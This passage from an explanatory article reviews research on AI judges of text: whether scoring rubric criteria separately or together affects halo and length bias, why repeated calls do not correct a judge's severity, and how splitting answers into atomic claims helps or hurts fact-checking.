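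Evaluators can sometimes judge a translation well by how it reads. For *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four translators look for errors in full Portuguese translations, first without the English original and a week later with it. When they assessed a single system, the translators found 24 errors on average without the original and 29 with it. When they compared two systems, the totals were about the same either way. In a review of the Great Wall of China, the machine had translated "wall" with three different Portuguese words, including the one for the wall of a room, which a reader can recognize as an error without knowing English.

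Picinini and Castilho judged that a reader could detect 98% of the reported errors from the translation alone, although the translators did not always detect them. Most of the exceptions were errors that left the Portuguese reading smoothly. One translation described a steep mountain ridge as "incredible", and another left out a sentence saying that customers need an account to bid in an auction. Seeing more of the translation does not expose an omission like that, because the text around the gap still makes sense.

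## AI judges scoring one criterion at a time or a whole rubric

Developers of AI judges often have the judge read the whole text and score one criterion at a time. Unlike grading a translation in isolated sentences, this doesn't hide any of the text. It resembles Lai and colleagues' experiment, in which each essay rater scored one trait, except that the same AI model usually scores every criterion.

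A rubric for the chatbot's reply about coffee might have three criteria: whether the health claims are accurate, whether the reply warns people with high blood pressure, and whether the writing is clear. A developer can send the judge the question, the reply and all three criteria in one call (a request to the model) and get three verdicts. Or the developer can make three calls, each with the question, the full reply and one criterion, and have a program combine the verdicts.

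| | One call for the whole rubric | One call per criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per reply | 1 | 3 |
| Reply in view | All of it | All of it |
| Criteria in view | All three | One |
| Earlier verdicts in view | Yes | No |

Scoring a whole rubric in one call can create a halo effect, because what a language model has already written influences what it writes next. If the judge has just marked a reply as inaccurate, that verdict can affect its rating for clarity. Separate calls share no memory, so an earlier verdict can't influence a later one. But the reply's length, formatting and tone are visible to the judge either way.

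*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics produce a single overall judgement, analytic rubrics score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics turn each criterion into a yes-or-no question. A judge can apply an analytic or atomic rubric in one call or in many, so judging a whole rubric in one call is not the same as giving one overall score.

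### Why developers separate criteria, and what it costs

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is an open-source framework that makes a separate call to the AI judge for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch worry that a judge scoring several criteria at once will confuse them or show a halo effect, and they cite earlier studies as evidence that separation helps. Their own tests varied the order of the options, the use of worked examples and the number of judges, but did not isolate the effect of separating the criteria.

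Scoring one criterion at a time takes many more calls than scoring a whole rubric at once. In one evaluation, two judges assessed three AI research tools on 65 questions, whose rubrics had 931 criteria in total. This took 5,586 judgements, whereas one call per answer from each judge would have taken 390 calls.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call raises the cost much less than the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by the same two researchers as *Autorubric*, compared the two methods using inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each model gave about 5,000 verdicts on 1,021 texts with each method. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.82 times as much for OpenAI's model, 1.79 times for Google's and 1.23 times for DeepSeek's. Most of the money pays for what the judge writes, including its reasoning, and it has to reason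 about every criterion either way.

OpenAI and DeepSeek also charged less when a request began with text they had recently processed. Autorubric puts the criterion before the text being graded, so OpenAI's discount covered the standing instructions but almost never the graded text. A developer who put the graded text first might save more.

Scoring criteria separately is a remedy for halo effects, but not for reliance on surface cues. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that Autorubric has no explicit correction for judges' preference for long answers. Scoring length in a separate call may not help much either. In their test on 100 chatbot conversations, which included a criterion for reply length, the judge recognised 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A language model produced both the conversations and the labels, so these figures may not hold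 for real conversations. Still, a judge that misses padding when asked about length may not discount it when asked about something else.

### Measuring halo in twelve essay judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited twelve AI essay judges with methods developed for human examiners. The models came from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. All twelve scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, and eleven also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection of student writing. The twelfth became unavailable partway through the study. Each judge scored every essay three times.

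An ENEM essay gets up to 200 points on each of five "competencies", for a total out of 1,000. In the main experiment, twelve judges each scored all five in one call. Their average totals ranged from 189 points below the human scores to 30 above, although their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56.

To measure halo, Sunkavalli first fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Leaving out a term for differences between repeated runs, it sets the log-odds of receiving score category *k* rather than the one below it at

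θ − α − δ − τ*ₖ*,

where θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the competency's difficulty and τ*ₖ* the difficulty of reaching category *k*. The residual is the gap between the actual score and the predicted one. Halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

Suppose the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument on two essays, but the judge gives the first essay 160 for both and the second 80 for both. The residuals rise and fall together, which suggests that an overall impression influenced both scores. If knowing the grammar residual didn't help predict the argument residual, halo would be zero.

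This measure can miss the bias that surface cues produce. If all the judges give long essays extra points on every competency, the model's estimates of those essays' quality rise and the residuals stay the same. An impression counts as halo only if it makes a judge's scores differ from the rest of the panel's. That impression may be right, as when one judge recognises the merit of an unusual essay that the others underrate.

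When judges scored all five competencies in one call, the average halo was 0.264, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli then had the six cheapest judges score 125 of the essays with a separate call for each competency, for a total of 3,750 calls. Halo fell in five of the six judges, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16.

This is good evidence that separate calls reduce halo, though Sunkavalli added the test after the planned analyses and calls it exploratory. Random error could explain part of the fall, because independent errors weaken the correlations between scores, as in exam marking. But random error alone would have to nearly double the variance of the residuals to halve the halo, which seems like a lot. Sunkavalli does not report whether the separate scores were also closer to the human scores.

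The remaining halo effect makes sense because the judge sees the same essay in all five calls and can form a similar overall impression each time.

### Do AI judges show more halo than people?

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli committed to testing whether AI judges' halo exceeded that of trained human raters by more than 0.10. The human figures came from two sets of ASAP essays that the raters had scored trait by trait. Human halo was close to zero in set 7 and 0.26 in set 8, with an average of 0.148. The AI judges averaged 0.264, a difference of 0.116, which narrowly met the criterion.

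But the AI figure came from Portuguese essays scored on ENEM's competencies, while the human figure came from English essays scored on different traits. Sunkavalli had eleven of the AI judges score the English essays on the traits the human raters used, then fitted one model to the human and AI scores together for each set.

| Essays | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | The two human raters |
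|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human in either set. This overturned the original result, and Sunkavalli reports no credible evidence that AI judges show a stronger halo effect than trained people.

The check doesn't show that people are worse, either. The human raters' halo ran from 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only their scores, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges'. This is probably because eleven AI judges outnumber two people, so the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the AI judges' opinion. When both people think better of an essay than the AI judges do, their shared opinion then looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and admits that the opposite result might not have prompted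 a second check.

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges tend to give similar scores on different criteria, even when the text is worse on some of them. The study tested older models. The tendency was strong for creative writing and weaker for role-play dialogues, where the judges deducted points for specific faults and rated each criterion independently.

Li and colleagues also found a drawback to judging one dimension at a time. When judges checked role-play dialogues on all dimensions together, the number of faults they reported levelled off, even when the dialogues contained more. Checking each dimension separately removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none. A narrower task may therefore make a judge more thorough but also more prone to false alarms.

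### Scores that add up too neatly

Halo can also make a judge's reasoning look more orderly than it is. In *What makes the whole?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Bhat and Varma examined how four models' trait scores relate to their overall scores for summaries, dialogues and essays. Combinations of the trait scores accounted for between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variation in the overall scores, so the judges appeared to build their overall scores from the parts.

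However, the models and people differed in which traits mattered most to them. Bhat and Varma compared the two orders of importance using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and found values from −0.07 to 0.20.

Halo could explain both findings. If a judge gives a text 4 for accuracy, 4 for clarity, 4 for organisation and 4 overall, any weighted average of the trait scores matches the overall score. When most texts are scored like this, the fit is excellent but the weights are close to arbitrary, so there is little reason for them to resemble human ones. The models could also really weight the traits differently from humans. In either case, a high R² doesn't show that a judge assessed each trait properly. When Bhat and Varma made texts worse on particular traits, judges with neatly decomposable scores did not necessarily respond to the change.

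Rubric structure accounted for 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined traits as model choice did. Developers who want to change how a judge weighs traits may therefore have more success redesigning the rubric than switching models.

### Why repeating a call doesn't correct it

Developers often run AI judges with some randomness, so the same call can produce different scores. Averaging several calls makes the result more stable, but it removes only the part of the error that varies from call to call. Suppose a judge's scores for an essay are wrong by *b* points on average and vary from call to call with variance *s*². If the judge scores the essay *k* times, the expected squared error of the average is

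*b*² + *s*²/*k*.

More calls shrink the second term and leave the first one alone.

Sunkavalli's harshest judge scored ENEM essays 189 points too low on average, if the human scores are taken as correct. Across the whole panel, the variance between repeated calls was 1,877, a standard deviation of about 43 points. If this judge varied by the same amount, its typical error (the square root of the expression above) would be 194 points with one call, 191 with three and 189 with a million. Its actual error with three calls was 243 points, because its gap from the human scores also varied from essay to essay. Repeating the call does not remove this variation if it recurs every time.

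Nine of the twelve judges reached a conventional standard of consistency (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect) with a single call, and the other three needed two calls. Turning off the randomness made one judge give identical scores every time. Yet on the English essays, even the best AI judge was closer to the human scores than a second trained rater did on only one of the four sets.

Sunkavalli had more success with a correction based on human scores. It measured the average gap between each judge's scores and human scores on 100 essays, then added that gap to the judge's other scores. This cut the panel's average error from 191 points to 160. The correction adjusts for a judge's severity but does not remove any tendency to favour particular essays, including long or polished ones.

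Neither repeating a call nor making a separate call for each criterion cancels out a model's severity or leniency, because the same model usually answers every call, whereas an exam board can split a script among several examiners. If the model gives an extra point for a confident tone on each of five criteria, the total is five points too high.

### Accuracy with the whole rubric in view

Scoring each criterion in a separate call could reduce halo without making the verdicts more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this more directly than Sunkavalli's audit. It compares three inexpensive judges on nine sets of texts with human ratings, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, learner essays and dialogues. Each judge receives the same criteria one at a time and as a whole rubric.

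| Judge | Change in accuracy, all nine sets | Change without the learner essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 |

The figures are percentage points, and a positive number means the judge did better when it scored the whole rubric in one call. Without the learner essays, no judge's change was statistically significant.

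The researchers also compared the two methods for each judge on each set, and four of the 27 comparisons showed a significant difference. On the learner essays, seeing the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 on chatbot replies. In the main analysis, only the two gains remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The results therefore give no general reason to expect separate calls to be more accurate.

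The gains on the learner essays may even have come from the halo effect. Luna was far too harsh, scoring 1.28 levels below the human ratings on a five-level scale, and seeing all six traits together reduced this gap to 1.05 levels. Its accuracy rose on syntax (from 13.2% to 30.6%), vocabulary and phraseology, but fell on cohesion (from 44.6% to 32.6%).

Results in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) suggest why cohesion might differ. The study tested another model, Llama 3.1 70B, on essays from the same collection. With short instructions, the model scored cohesion only 0.12 points lower than people did, but syntax 0.48 lower and grammar 1.04 lower. If Luna has similar tendencies, letting the traits influence one another would pull its cohesion scores down, away from the human ratings, and push its other scores up towards them.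 That fits the changes in accuracy, though the comparison did not measure halo. It would also mean that the halo had partly offset Luna's tendency to score too harshly, so removing the halo alone would make most of the scores less accurate.

Switching between scoring one criterion at a time and scoring the whole rubric changed many individual verdicts, but so did repeating the same call. Luna's verdicts differed between the two methods in 24.3% of cases, DeepSeek's in 22.6% and Gemini's in 11.6%. To find out how much of this was chance, the researchers repeated the whole-rubric calls for about a tenth of the texts, which changed 13.8% of Luna's verdicts, 12.1% of DeepSeek's and 7.4% of Gemini's. On those texts, the share of verdicts that changed was higher when switching methods than when repeating a call, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. The researchers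 ran the two methods eight days apart, so a model update could account for some of the difference.

The judges also made the same mistakes as each other under both methods. The researchers looked at the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, on the seven sets with graded scales. The three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% of the time with the whole rubric in one call. Independent errors would have matched Jev's in about half of the cases.

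Errors that persist when each criterion is scored in its own call can't be caused mainly by verdicts influencing one another within a call. The same surface cue may sway all the models, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubric left out. The researchers tentatively suggest the second explanation, but they did not alter any cues, so the shared errors don't show which is right.

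### Length under holistic and analytic rubrics

Kucia and colleagues compared how strongly human and AI scores correlate with essays' word counts. They used one collection with a single overall score per essay and two with separate trait scores.

| Essays | Scores | Human correlation with length | Llama 3.1 70B correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
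| DREsS | Three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

They conclude that the model is less sensitive to length than people are when it gives an overall score. But noise in the model's scores would also lower their correlation with length. If the model's scores depended on length only through the quality that human scorers see, their expected correlation with length would be the human correlation multiplied by the correlation between the human and AI scores. The agreement between the two on ASAP 2.0 was about 0.6, which gives 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.43. The observed 0.47 is slightly higher, so it is not much evidence that the model is less sensitive to length.

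The same reasoning makes the ELLIPSE result more worrying. If the model agreed perfectly with people, its scores would correlate with length at only 0.18. The actual correlation is 0.33, which suggests that the model rewards length, or something that tends to accompany it, more than people do.

Differences between the essays may explain why AI judges in the table appear more biased towards length, relative to people, when they score traits separately. Each kind of scoring was used on a different collection. ASAP 2.0 contains persuasive essays by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 16, while ELLIPSE contains essays by people learning English. The human correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.18 between the two, so the writers, tasks and human scoring practices may matter more than the form of the rubric. Kucia and colleagues also did not compare scoring all the traits in one call with scoring them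 in separate calls.

A better test would have the same judge score the same essays both ways. Sunkavalli did this with eleven judges and 125 ENEM essays, asking for one score out of 1,000 instead of five separate scores. The change shifted severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. Sunkavalli did not examine whether it also changed the effect of length. Separating length from quality would also require padding some of the essays without improving them.

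### Guessing the verdict without reading the answer

A judge's verdict may also depend on how a criterion is worded. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected an AI judge's verdicts on medical chatbot replies from four models and trained a second program to predict those verdicts from the text of the criteria alone.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because always giving the most common verdict would produce the right answer up to 89% of the time. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on criteria the judge marked as met and the success rate on those it marked as unmet. Always giving the same verdict scores 0.50 on this measure. The program scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the replies.

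This doesn't necessarily mean that the wording biased the judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Without reading any answers, a teacher could predict that more pupils will fail a question about an obscure drug interaction than one about drinking water. The criteria the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and used words like "not" and "fail" more often, but they may also have demanded more.

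Two further experiments reduce this ambiguity by changing one thing at a time. In the first, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write one reply that met a criterion and another that violated it. The judge accepted the good reply and rejected the bad one in only 37.7% of the 493 pairs. It made the opposite choice in 17.8% and gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. In the second experiment, they kept the reply and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's.

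The judge often failed to respond to either the reply or the criterion, so something else must have influenced many of its verdicts. It was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model, and current judges probably do much better. Some of the replies and reversed criteria may also have been faulty, although the researchers inspected them by hand. The result still matters for fragmentation because the judge was already scoring one criterion at a time. Separate calls keep one verdict from influencing the next, but they don't ensure that the judge bases its verdict on the text.

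### Less halo with the same bias

Scoring each criterion in a separate call could halve halo without making a judge any less sensitive to style. For example, a judge's reaction to a confident tone might account for 0.16 of the variance of its residuals on each criterion, a general impression that varies from call to call for another 0.15, and factors specific to the criterion for the remaining 0.69.

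When the judge scores all the criteria in one call, the scores share both the reaction to tone and the general impression, so their residuals correlate at 0.31. In separate calls, the general impression varies independently but the tone of the text is still the same, so the correlation falls to 0.16. These are the medians Sunkavalli found before and after separating the calls. In this example, though, a confident tone raises every score by as much in separate calls as in a single call.

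The division of the variance is invented, and a different one could produce the same medians with a smaller effect of tone after separation. Sunkavalli's data can't distinguish these possibilities because the audit did not vary tone or any other surface cue.

None of these studies shows that reducing halo makes AI judges rely less on style. Lukassen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this directly. Splitting a question into six criteria slightly raised the average effect of surface cues in most models, but the experiment did not measure halo.

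A researcher could test this by rewriting Sunkavalli's 125 essays in a more confident tone without changing their content. The six judges would then score each version twice, once with a single call for all five competencies and once with a separate call for each. This would take 9,000 calls, which would cost less than $40 at the average price Sunkavalli paid (about $460 for 110,571 calls).

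## AI judges checking an answer claim by claim or step by step

Claim decomposition splits an answer into separate statements, and the AI judge usually checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia without seeing the rest of the answer. By contrast, a judge that scores one criterion at a time still reads the whole text.

The method spread after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used it to grade chatbots' biographies of 183 people. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Suppose a chatbot writes that Anna Berg, an invented chemist, was born in Oslo in 1950 and won a national prize in 1985. This splits into five facts:

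- Anna Berg is a chemist.
- Anna Berg was born in Oslo.
- Anna Berg was born in 1950.
- Anna Berg won a national prize.
- Anna Berg won the prize in 1985.

The score is the share of facts that the source supports. If Wikipedia confirms everything except the birthplace, the biography scores 4/5, or 80%.

Min and colleagues found whole sentences too coarse for checking facts, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. A judge that can only pass or fail a whole sentence gives the same fail to a sentence with one wrong date as to one that is entirely made up.

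### Fewer cues in view

A judge that receives one plain sentence at a time can't see the answer's headings, length or confident opening paragraph. Bullet points and tone mostly disappear when a program rewrites a reply as atomic facts, whereas handwriting stays visible when an exam board splits a script. In the toy calculation of an evaluator's weights, the evaluator lost context but could still see the cue. Claim decomposition can remove both, so it could make a judge less dependent on style even with less evidence.

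Length can still affect the score, because the score is the percentage of an answer's facts that the source supports. An answer with 12 supported facts out of 20 scores 60%. If the chatbot adds 20 obvious truths and corrects nothing, the score rises to 32/40, or 80%. A chatbot can also score 100% by stating only three facts that are hard to get wrong. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores what an answer leaves out, so a model may score higher by writing less.

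The score also depends on the program that splits the text into facts. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that the same text will get different scores if two programs split it into different numbers of facts. A program can also correct the text by accident. If a chatbot gives the wrong birth date for Lanny Flaherty and the program writes down the right one, the judge will approve a fact that the chatbot never stated.

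### Facts without their qualifiers

Splitting a sentence into separate facts can change its meaning. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. One existing program extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" from it as a separate fact. A source that counts the overseas departments, or describes another year, would contradict that fact, so the judge may mark part of a correct statement as false.

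Omitting who said something can turn a report into an opinion. In the *FActScore* study, the chatbot PerplexityAI wrote that Chadwick Boseman's achievements would "surely prove to be as heroic" as those of the characters he played. Wikipedia attributes the same words to a journalist, Steve Rose. Whether Rose wrote this can be checked, but no source can establish that it is true. Here the chatbot omitted the attribution, but a program that removed "Rose wrote that" from an accurate answer would create the same problem.

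Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supported government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits the electric vehicle context, though it looks complete. A search might then find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the judge would reject a claim that was true of what he said on the podcast.

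A missing qualifier can also make a claim too easy to confirm. If a text describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, a program might extract "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the judge would approve the claim. The original sentence may well be true, but the evidence would be unrelated to it.

### Putting the context back

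The usual remedy is decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that it can stand on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, adds missing details from the surrounding text in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". If a sentence has several possible meanings and the context doesn't make clear which is right, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are unambiguous.

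Deciding how much context a claim needs is hard. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency doesn't name the court, but only one court fits. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether the missing context would change the verdict. For each claim, a language model writes a second version with as much context as possible. A program searches for evidence on each version separately, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports that version. If the two verdicts agree, the missing context was harmless by this test.

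They applied the test to claims that four programs had extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers, using two search engines. The verdicts on the shorter and fuller versions differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the program and search engine, or about three or four claims in a 30-claim answer. These claims still lacked context even though all four programs are designed to restore it. For another 7.0% to 9.8% of claims, the judge approved both versions, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one, as in the Miller example.

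Some of these differences may come from the searches, because a longer claim leads to different search terms and pages, which could change the verdict even if the added words don't matter. The test also measures only whether the verdict changes, not which verdict is correct.

Adding context also has a drawback, because it can pack several facts into one claim. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), a simple method of restoring context did this unnecessarily for 9.6% of claims, and another method for 1.7%. A claim that contains a number, a year and a geographical exception fails if any of them is wrong, which is the problem atomic facts were meant to solve.

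Liu and colleagues' system, TriQua, tries to avoid both problems. It stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as qualifiers. The judge sees all three parts together but can mark each one separately. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3 instead of zero.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies with scores from human fact-checkers. With each of five language models, TriQua had a smaller average error than either of the two competing systems. Its average error ranged from 7.85 to 8.45 percentage points, against 8.73 to 8.95 for VeriScore, which keeps a claim and its qualifiers in one sentence. The improvement was less than a percentage point. The human fact-checkers had also scored the biographies one atomic fact at a time, so the comparison doesn't show whether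 a reader of the whole biography would agree with TriQua's scores.

Judges performed better on short claims when the claims were not split. Liu and colleagues gave judges a claim with the relevant evidence and measured performance with F1, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims. The table shows the results for two of the language models.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-122B |
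|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker (bare facts without qualifiers) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

TriQua rejected too many true claims because a single rejected part was enough to fail the whole claim. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of true parts and its errors are independent, a true claim with three parts passes only 0.95³, or 86%, of the time. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors and attributed them mainly to this strictness and to faulty or ambiguous labels in the test. The test supplied the evidence for each claim. Splitting might work better when the judge must find its own evidence, because a narrow claim allows a more precise search.

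### True facts in a false story

Even if every claim keeps its qualifiers, the claims can add up to something false. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked chatbots for biographies of people who share a name. One model described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth date with an American football figure's death date. Checked claim by claim, this biography scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact.

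Chiang and Lee's solution is to group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and check the whole group against that person's page. This lowered the score of a biography of the explorer John Hemming that mixed in two other men from 100% to 71%. When people applied the method to biographies by two of the models, the scores were 8% to 16% lower than under the original method.

As in the machine translation that gave one festival two names, the error is in how the parts fit together. A reader of the translation could notice that the names differed, but nothing in Hanley's biography looks wrong to someone who doesn't already know that there were two men. Even a judge shown the whole text would therefore have to check that all the evidence is about the same person.

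In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) kept the events true but changed the order in which they were told. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy then goes out with John. Telling the events in another order suggests that her going out with John provoked the violence.

They built 1,303 sets of summaries like this from books and television scripts. Each set contained a correct summary and four misleading ones, which differed in how many pairs of events were in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts 10% of pairs out of order. Judges compared each summary with the original text and scored how well it matched.

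GPT-4o mini judged the summaries both whole and claim by claim. The figures are roughly the percentage of comparisons in which the correct summary outscored a misleading one, so random guessing would give 50.

| Pairs of events in the wrong order | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | 68.77 | 50.85 |
| 55–65% | 66.39 | 51.06 |
| 30–40% | 63.17 | 50.24 |
| 5–15% | 58.57 | 49.65 |
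| Average | 64.23 | 50.45 |

The whole-summary judge was poor, and the claim-by-claim judge was no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones should do better when they see the whole text. A more capable model wouldn't help much with claim-by-claim checking, though, because each claim is true on its own and the judge can no longer see the order. Zheng and colleagues' own system, which also checks the order of events, beat existing text-splitting methods by more than 8%.

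This loss of evidence doesn't show that the claim-by-claim judge relied more on surface cues. The whole-summary judge didn't seem to rely on narrative style, since its scores stayed much the same when Zheng and colleagues retold the summaries using devices such as flashbacks while keeping their meaning.

The problem extends beyond mixed-up names and dates. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a way to build misleading narratives from truthful fragments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth could lose what the original implied, since readers infer more than a text literally states.

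### Splitting the answer or the reference

A claim-by-claim judge can also miss what an answer leaves out. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* by comparing four judge designs. Each judge decided whether a reference (a model answer) supported the answer fully, partially or not at all. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported.

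| Design | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Splitting the answer | Lists the answer's claims and checks each against the reference |
| Holistic rubric | Judges correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims |
| Splitting the reference | Lists the reference's claims and checks whether the answer covers each |
| Splitting both | Makes both lists |

In every design in Zhang's experiment, the judge read the question, the whole answer and the whole reference in one call, whereas a judge in *FActScore* may see only a single fact. Like scoring one criterion at a time, the experiment divided the judgement but let the judge see all the evidence.

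The questions came from three public collections, 200 from each. Each question had two answers, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. The other gave only half of the expected answers for ASQA, whose questions can have several correct answers, and half of the list for QAMPARI, whose questions ask for lists. For TruthfulQA, it was wrong, typically a common misconception.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on ASQA. Zhang ran only two of the designs with Sonnet 4.6.

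| Judge | Splitting the answer | Holistic rubric | Splitting the reference | Splitting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | – | – |

The models scored 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points higher with the holistic rubric than when they split the answer, and 12.5 to 21.3 points higher when they split the reference than with the holistic rubric. When they split the answer, two of the models scored barely above 50%, the score a judge would get by calling every answer fully supported.

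One of the questions asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, work on the bridge began on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch began only in October 1928. The incomplete answer gives just the 1923 date. If the judge splits the answer into claims, it lists only that date, which the reference supports, so the verdict is "supported". If it splits the reference, its list also includes the arch date, and it finds that the answer omits it. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the answer, 46.5% with the holistic rubric and 87% when it split the reference.

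The wording of the instructions might explain part of this, because the holistic rubric mentioned completeness and the main instructions for splitting the answer did not. Zhang also tried splitting instructions that mentioned completeness. With these, Opus still scored 78% on 50 ASQA answers, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the holistic rubric.

When a judge splits only the reference, it lists what the answer should contain, so it may overlook something false that the answer adds. This experiment couldn't reveal that weakness because none of its answers combined everything in the reference with an invented extra. Its incomplete answers also suited the method, because Zhang made them by leaving out the kind of material whose absence the list makes easy to notice. Splitting both the reference and the answer should catch omissions and false additions, but it was less accurate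 on ASQA than splitting the reference alone and used more text.

Splitting the answer into claims did better on TruthfulQA, where the fault was a false claim. It was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric with all four models, and significantly more accurate with Gemini Flash Lite (96.25% against 93%) and Sonnet (97.5% against 94.5%). In one example, the answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference was that it depends on the country. Opus correctly rejected the answer when checking it claim by claim, but called it partially supported under the holistic rubric. Zhang suggests that checking claims one at a time helps a judge notice contradictions.

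### How complete should an answer be?

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and was less strict about completeness than the original rule. For example, one answer correctly said that the states ratified the 13th Amendment on 6 December 1865, but it left out the amendment's passage in January, which the reference also covers. The answer is incomplete under the original rule, but Zhang counted it as supported. Zhang's labels differed from the original ones on nine answers, all from ASQA and all for this reason.

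Those nine answers reversed the order of the designs. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 60 under the original labels and then under Zhang's.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer | 53 → 54 | 49 → 54 | 48 → 55 |
| Holistic rubric | 55 → 52 | 50 → 53 | 50 → 53 |
| Splitting the reference | 59 → 50 | 56 → 51 | 55 → 52 |

The judges' verdicts are the same under both rules, so a judge that detects the missing date in January gains a point under the strict rule and loses one under the looser rule. Splitting the answer scores higher under the looser rule because judges that do so rarely detect omissions, which is an advantage only when omissions don't matter. The lead over the holistic rubric is only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts. But the reversal shows that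 a developer needs to decide whether an answer must be complete before choosing what to split.

Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, kept the two questions apart when they graded chatbots' legal answers. Their system splits the answer to measure precision (*P*), the share of its points that the reference supports. It separately splits the reference to measure recall (*R*), the share of the required points that the answer covers. It then combines them, giving more weight to recall:

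F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*).

In the paper's example, four of the six points in a chatbot's answer on medical malpractice are supported, so precision is 0.67. The answer covers three of four requirements, so recall is 0.75. Together these give an F2 score of 0.73.

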